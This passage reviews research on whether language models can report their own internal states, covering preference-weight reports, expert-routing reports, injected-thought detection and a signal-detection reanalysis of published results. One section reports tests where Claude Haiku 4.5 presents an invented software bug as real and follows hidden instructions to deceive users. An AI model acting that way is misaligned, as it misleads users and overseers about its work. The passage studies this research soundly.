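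General knowledge is no help if the state is random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

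score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ is the attribute's value, rescaled. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with rescaled values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 64 on these two attributes, and one with 0.5 and 0.7 scores 12, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the higher ceiling.

The researchers showed the models 50 choices per character but never the weights. They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported and learned weights.

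| Model | Before learning the choices | After learning the choices | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models can't have memorised the answers from that training. In people, the highest correlation found between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

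Training on reports also improved models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This is weaker evidence that the models read an internal state, since common sense could inform both the choice and the report. The training may have taught the models to express such guesses better on the requested scale. Having another model predict the same weights would show how much of the improvement is possible without access to the first model's internal states.

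Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports. To distinguish this from introspection, researchers need to compare what happens inside the model when it chooses with what happens when it reports.

### Shared computation between choices and reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) made that comparison in open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They repeated the training on choices, without any training on reports, in Qwen3 models of several sizes. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

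The 32B model learned to choose as intended before it learned to report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. The smaller models also learned to choose as intended but never reported accurately, and the reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their actual preferences. Gemma 4 31B learned to report accurately without the delay, so accurate reporting doesn't always emerge late and suddenly.

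Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive groups of layers to find where the preferences were stored. Removals affected both choices and reports five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the first. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put it into words to use it. A second experiment supports this. The 14B model reported poorly when they trained all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences early.

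They then built 32 pairs of adapters, each pair trained on the same new character. One adapter sat on top of the checkpoint that reported well and the other on the checkpoint that reported badly. For each adapter they scored how much every component contributed to choosing (a) and to reporting (b), and compared the two lists of scores:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, the components that mattered most for both reporting and choosing were in layer 38. In the others, the most important components for reporting were also in layer 38, but those for choosing were in layer 49.

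As a causal check, researchers switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task, choosing or reporting, and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This makes it less likely that choosing and reporting rely on separately learned information, as they would under causal bypassing.

The similarity scores overlap too much to judge an individual model from its score. Every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint, so this comparison can't fully separate accurate reporting from other effects of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low similarity score may be right for reasons unrelated to how it chooses.

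Even complete overlap would not show that the model observes its decisions as they happen. As in the Spider-Man example, it may use one stored description, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", both to choose and to report. The report would then be grounded in a learned preference.

### Reports about the current run

Geiping trained mixture-of-experts models to report internal values that change from token to token. In these models, a router in each layer picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. Other questions were about the probabilities of possible next tokens and about logit lens readings.

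The right answer changes during training, because every update to the weights can change which expert handles a token. Answers recorded earlier would describe a state the model is no longer in, and the model could learn them only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same forward pass that the training step used. Some tokens go to the same expert most of the time, so Geiping also kept a table of the most common answers and gave a tenth of the usual weight to questions that the table could answer.

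The main model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to answer most kinds of question, but not questions about the top expert's share of the routing weight. A Qwen model with 256 experts per layer also learned to name the top expert at well above the chance rate of 1 in 256. The skill carried over to longer conversations and to questions about the tokens in an earlier answer about routing.

When an answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the current one. This is some evidence that their reports track their internal states, but it isn't decisive, because the training kept supplying the current answers. Two further tests came closer to separating the models' internal states from what the models had learned about them.

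In one test, Geiping forced the router to pick different experts, which had never happened in training. The models trained on free-form conversations still did better than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. Their reports therefore depend partly on the actual routing. The other test used rounding errors. Running a text alone or alongside others can produce tiny numerical differences, which sometimes change the router's pick when two experts are nearly tied. The text is identical in both cases, so a model can't infer the router's pick from it. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts but did no better than chance at identifying which one the router had picked. It may infer much of its answer from the context, or it may detect the routing too coarsely to register such small differences.

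The study is also a limited test of Perez and Long's hope that honesty would generalise, since the training covered only a narrow set of technical questions. After training, the models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on some introspection questions, but their scores on honesty and truthfulness were broadly unchanged. Learning to report which expert handled a token apparently did little to make the models more honest elsewhere.

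### Reflections that change the model

Gurnee and colleagues trained reports for a different purpose. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and asked it a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. The model wrote a reflection with principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then trained it to produce the same reflection without the principles. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

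The model behaved more honestly in later tests, even though nobody asked it for a reflection. In one test, it had to write a progress summary after being placed in a transcript where an agent had invented a software bug. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the invention and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In another test, where it was given hidden instructions to deceive users, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

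After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens before the model answered. Ablating 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score on the invented bugs back to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. The improvement therefore depended on the new representations. On the deception test, ablating 63 directions raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, so other changes must account for much of the improvement there.

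The reflections began as trained artifacts, since their wording came from a list of principles and not from a record of the model's state. Training on them then changed that state, and with it the model's behaviour. If the model now writes that it is considering honesty, this may be more accurate than before, but training could have produced both the statement and the state it describes. Researchers would have to test whether the reflection is also based on that state by ablating the honesty-related directions while the model works on the task, restoring them before it reflects, and checking whether the reflection changes.

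## A combined test, worked through with published numbers

A model that never reports a change to its activations may have no information about the change, or it may have the information but tend to answer no. If a model often reports changes, it may be responding to any disturbance. Researchers need more than one measurement to separate these possibilities, and they can do it by applying several of the methods for testing blindsight and confidence to the same state.

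Ferrara has published the closest thing to a full protocol for models, with sham trials, random changes, a text-only observer, and a model trained to succeed at the task. It lacks a forced choice. Ferrara asked models which layer had changed but let them answer that they didn't know, which they did on 967 of 1,184 trials. Yoshida and Isa's monkey experiment combined a forced choice with a yes/no task.

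### Setting up the trials

The researcher needs a state whose presence they control. Suppose the prompt contains two plain sentences. On test trials, the researcher adds the vector for "oceans" to the model's activations at one of the sentences, then removes it before asking the model anything. On sham trials, they add nothing.

Test and sham trials must match in every other respect, including details that seem harmless. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 because some other numbers led the model to report thoughts that nobody had injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

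Each comparison should use one injection strength and score each concept separately. At a single strength, Gemma 3 27B never detected 63 of the 500 concepts Macar and colleagues tested, and it detected another 55 at least 90% of the time. An overall hit rate of 20% could therefore mean that a model detects every concept one time in five, or that it always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest.

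### Asking two questions about one state

For the yes/no question, the researcher asks the model whether anyone injected a thought at the first sentence. For the forced choice, the researcher tells the model that one of the two sentences had an injection and asks which. Injecting at each sentence in turn cancels any preference for answering "first". The √2 conversion used for the blindsight patient GY puts both sensitivities on the same scale.

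The model answers with a position rather than naming the concept, because a vector for "oceans" makes the word "oceans" more likely but has no obvious connection to "first" or "second".

Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B both yes/no and forced-choice questions, but their results can't be used for this comparison. The two prompts differed in length, and the best forced-choice score came from a layer that the yes/no test skipped.

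### Moving the criterion

Sensitivity is hard to measure when a model gives no false alarms. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1.7 and is tested on 100 trials of each kind. If its criterion, c, is also 1.7, it says yes on about 20% of test trials and 0.5% of sham trials, and the standard error of d′ is roughly 0.5. If c is 0, the rates are 80% and 20%, and the standard error falls to 0.2. The researcher should therefore try to get the model to say yes often enough to produce some false alarms.

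One way is to change how often injections occur, as Yoshida and Isa did with targets. Their monkeys' criteria closely followed the proportion of trials with targets. A model that starts each trial in a new conversation can't learn the proportion from experience, so the researcher has to state it or include earlier trials in the prompt. In one prompt, Macar and colleagues gave the injection rate as 20%, though it was 50%, and told the model to be conservative. The models still detected some injections and gave no false alarms, so this prompt didn't help measure sensitivity. A prompt that overstated the rate and told the model to be less conservative might help. The researcher could also award points for hits, subtract points for false alarms, and vary the amounts.

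A model may also simply prefer the word "No". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated this preference from a reluctance to act by asking models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. A preference for "No" makes the model look more cautious on the first wording and less cautious on the second.

The same method would work for injections. Suppose c is 1.7 for the question "Did anyone inject a thought?" and 0.5 for "Was this a control trial?" after recoding the answers. The average, 1.1, is the model's bias against reporting an injection. Half the difference, 0.6, is its bias toward answering "No". In Dong and colleagues' study, the bias toward "No" accounted for most of the apparent conservatism in four of 16 models, while the other twelve remained conservative without it.

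Graded confidence ratings provide several criteria at once, as Fleming and Lau describe. The hit and false alarm rates at these criteria show whether the evidence has the same spread on test and sham trials. The spreads differed in Yoshida and Isa's monkeys, so the researchers used a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads.

### Controls, outsiders and new states

Control questions test whether an injection changes answers to unrelated questions, but researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes injecting vectors into Llama 3.1 8B while asking whether 1 + 1 = 3. Across layers and injection strengths, the shifts on this question and on the detection question had a correlation of 0.999. The paper treats this as confirmation that the model's yeses reflect genuine sensitivity. Hahami and colleagues found the same correlation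 in the same model and attributed its answers to a general shift. Their interpretation is more convincing, because a model that was detecting injections should change its answer about injections without changing its arithmetic.

Injecting random vectors tests whether any disturbance would produce the same reports. The random vectors need to alter the model's output as much as the injected vector does, since two vectors of equal size can have very different effects. Ferrara achieved a close match only in Qwen2.5-7B. In most of the eight models, random changes produced more reports than the intended ones did. In Phi-4, for example, the rates were 58% for random changes and 30% for intended ones. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as their concept vectors barely changed the probability of a yes answer. They matched only size, so the noise may have disrupted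 the model less than the concept vectors did.

A matched prompt puts something odd in the text instead of in the activations. The researcher could insert an out-of-place word and make it less conspicuous until the model locates it as often as it locates the injection. The word then serves the same purpose as the faint targets in the monkeys' undamaged field. If yes/no sensitivity is lower than forced-choice sensitivity only for injections, the gap is not a general feature of hard questions.

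An unaltered copy of the model then gets the same text, including anything the first model wrote before its report, and answers the same questions. If the copy does as well as the first model, the first model's report could have come from the text.

Finally, the researcher repeats the test with states that were not used to train the model to report. Ferrara did this with the model trained to succeed. After learning from 400 directions, it perfectly classified 100 test trials and 100 sham trials with new directions. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind under Ferrara's correction. A perfect score on 1,000 of each would give 6.58.

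### Recalculating Lindsey's result

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 and no false alarms in 100 sham trials. If we treat the success rate as 20 hits in 100 trials, we can calculate d′ and c, which the paper does not report. All the calculations below are new and, unless otherwise noted, assume that the signal and noise distributions have equal spreads.

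The zero needs a correction, because z(0) is minus infinity. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared two common ones. The first replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2N), here 0.5%. The second adds 0.5 to every count, including the hits and misses. With the first correction,

d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.005) = −0.84 + 2.58 ≈ 1.7

c = −(−0.84 − 2.58)/2 ≈ 1.7

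The second gives almost the same values. A model with this sensitivity should choose correctly between two alternatives about 89% of the time, even though it answers yes to only a fifth of injections. The low hit rate may therefore reflect a conservative criterion more than a lack of information.

The 89% is a prediction, since Lindsey did not run a forced-choice test. It may be too low, because a hit required the model to name the concept as well as detect it, while any claim of detection counted as a false alarm. It may also be too high, because the 20% comes from the best layer and strength.

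Unequal spreads could matter more. When Cacioli plotted z(H) against z(F) for three models answering factual questions, the slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.9. Equal spreads would give a slope of 1. Nobody knows the slope for reports of injected thoughts, but if it were 0.6, Lindsey's rates would imply a forced-choice score of only 73%.

Opus 4.1 detected 9 of 100 random vectors, each scaled to the size of a concept vector at four times the usual strength. That gives a d′ of about 1.2 and an expected forced-choice score of 81%. The model's sensitivity to random and concept vectors may therefore differ less than the hit rates of 9% and 20% suggest.

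Changing the prompt can change sensitivity too. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment, Opus 4.1 said it was experiencing something unusual on 42% of injection trials and 20% of sham trials. These rates give a c of about 0.5, much lower than before, but d′ also falls to about 0.6. The explanation seems to have helped the model detect injections while making it more cautious about reporting them.

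### Recalculating the effect of weakening refusal

When Macar and colleagues weakened the internal direction linked to refusal, detection in Gemma rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the true false alarm rate was originally 0.5%, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while c fell from 1.9 to 0.55. The expected forced-choice score would have risen only from 83% to 90%. Much of the gain in detection therefore came from a lower threshold for saying yes.

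The 0.5% is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it. The hit rates stay the same throughout.

| False alarm rate used instead of zero | Lindsey: d′ | Lindsey: c | Macar, before: d′ | Macar, before: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.5% (half a false alarm in 100) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| 0.25% (a quarter in 100) | 1.97 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 2.02 |
| 0.05% (half in 1,000) | 2.45 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 2.26 |

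The 3% row uses roughly the highest true rate consistent with no false alarms in 100 trials. The 0.25% row is also reasonable, because *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability* (Brown and White) recommends adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count.

In every row, Gemma's criterion fell sharply, to 0.55 after the change. The rise in sensitivity is less certain, and would disappear if the original false alarm rate was below about 0.12%. If the slope is 0.6, a change in criterion alone could explain both results. The original false alarm rate would then have been about 0.002%, too low for most experiments to detect.

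Corrections can even create an apparent effect. In one of Ferrara's comparisons, d′ was 0.232 over 192 pairs of trials, though the AUROC was 0.5026, close to chance. One yes among the altered trials and none among the sham trials would produce both figures. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models could tell if they had generated a word pair or read it in the prompt, similarly warns that a low false alarm rate can make d′ look high.

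Researchers with access to the logits can avoid some of this, because they can estimate the false-alarm rate without waiting for a false alarm. In Hahami and colleagues' sham condition, Llama 3.1 8B's NO logit was 3.96 above its YES logit, which implies a 1.9% chance of answering YES if the model must choose between the two.

### How to read the combined results

The table assumes enough trials to measure both sensitivities and a criterion that the researcher has succeeded in moving.

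| Reading | Yes/no answers | Forced choice | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response bias | Few yeses, or many, but d′ stays the same as c moves | Same d′ after conversion | Reversed wording shows how much is a preference for one word |
| Blindsight-like omission | d′ near zero, or well below forced choice, wherever c is | Well above chance | The gap is absent for equally hard cues in the text |
| Generic disturbance | More yeses on test trials | May locate a change, but can't tell the target state from a random one | Random vectors or unrelated questions produce the same shift |
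| Inference from public cues | Above chance | Above chance | A copy with only the text does as well |
| Grounded report | Above chance | Above chance, with similar d′ after conversion | The effect is specific to the state, holds for new states, and disappears when the researcher removes the state |

More than one reading can be correct. A model's reports could be grounded but infrequent because its criterion for reporting is conservative, and Opus 4.1 may be such a case. Without a forced-choice result, nobody can tell whether its missed injections are due to response bias or to something more like blindsight.

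Whether a response to random vectors is evidence of a grounded report also depends on what the model claims. The response supports a claim only that something disturbed the model's processing, but it counts against a claim that the disturbance was about oceans. A grounded report of either kind may still come from first-order processing, since none of these tests can establish that the model represents the state as its own.

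### Where the analogy with patients breaks down

Researchers can compare yes/no and forced-choice answers much more cleanly in a model than in GY, because they can reset the model after every answer, or give the same activations to two copies and ask each a different question. A patient remembers earlier trials, gets tired and may learn from the test.

d′ means something different for a model than for a person. Signal detection theory assumes that the evidence inside a person varies even when the stimulus doesn't. If a model gets the same sham prompt twice, its activations before the answer are the same apart from tiny rounding errors. Its answers vary because the program samples tokens at random and because researchers change the concept or the prompt. A model's d′ therefore describes its performance on a chosen set of trials, and another set of concepts could give a different value.

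The denials have different origins too. Ko and Lau suggested that a blindsight patient keeps a criterion that suited their vision before the injury. Gemma acquired its firm "no" only in post-training, so it had no such criterion to keep. Developers can also change a criterion deliberately. Dong and colleagues steered copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This shifted the models' criteria without significantly changing their sensitivity. A model's reluctance to report a state may therefore reflect a developer's choice about how the assistant should talk.

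Finally, the disc that GY failed to report was outside his brain, whereas an injected vector is part of the computation that produces the answer. It can change the model's criterion as well as its evidence, and it can directly influence a forced choice. Macar and colleagues started some of Gemma's replies with a claim to have detected a thought and had the model name it. Resetting the gates, the features that push Gemma towards "no", had cut detection sharply, but it lowered the model's success at naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. A model that denies an injection but names the concept when made to answer resembles a patient with blindsight, although the injected vector may have supplied the name directly.
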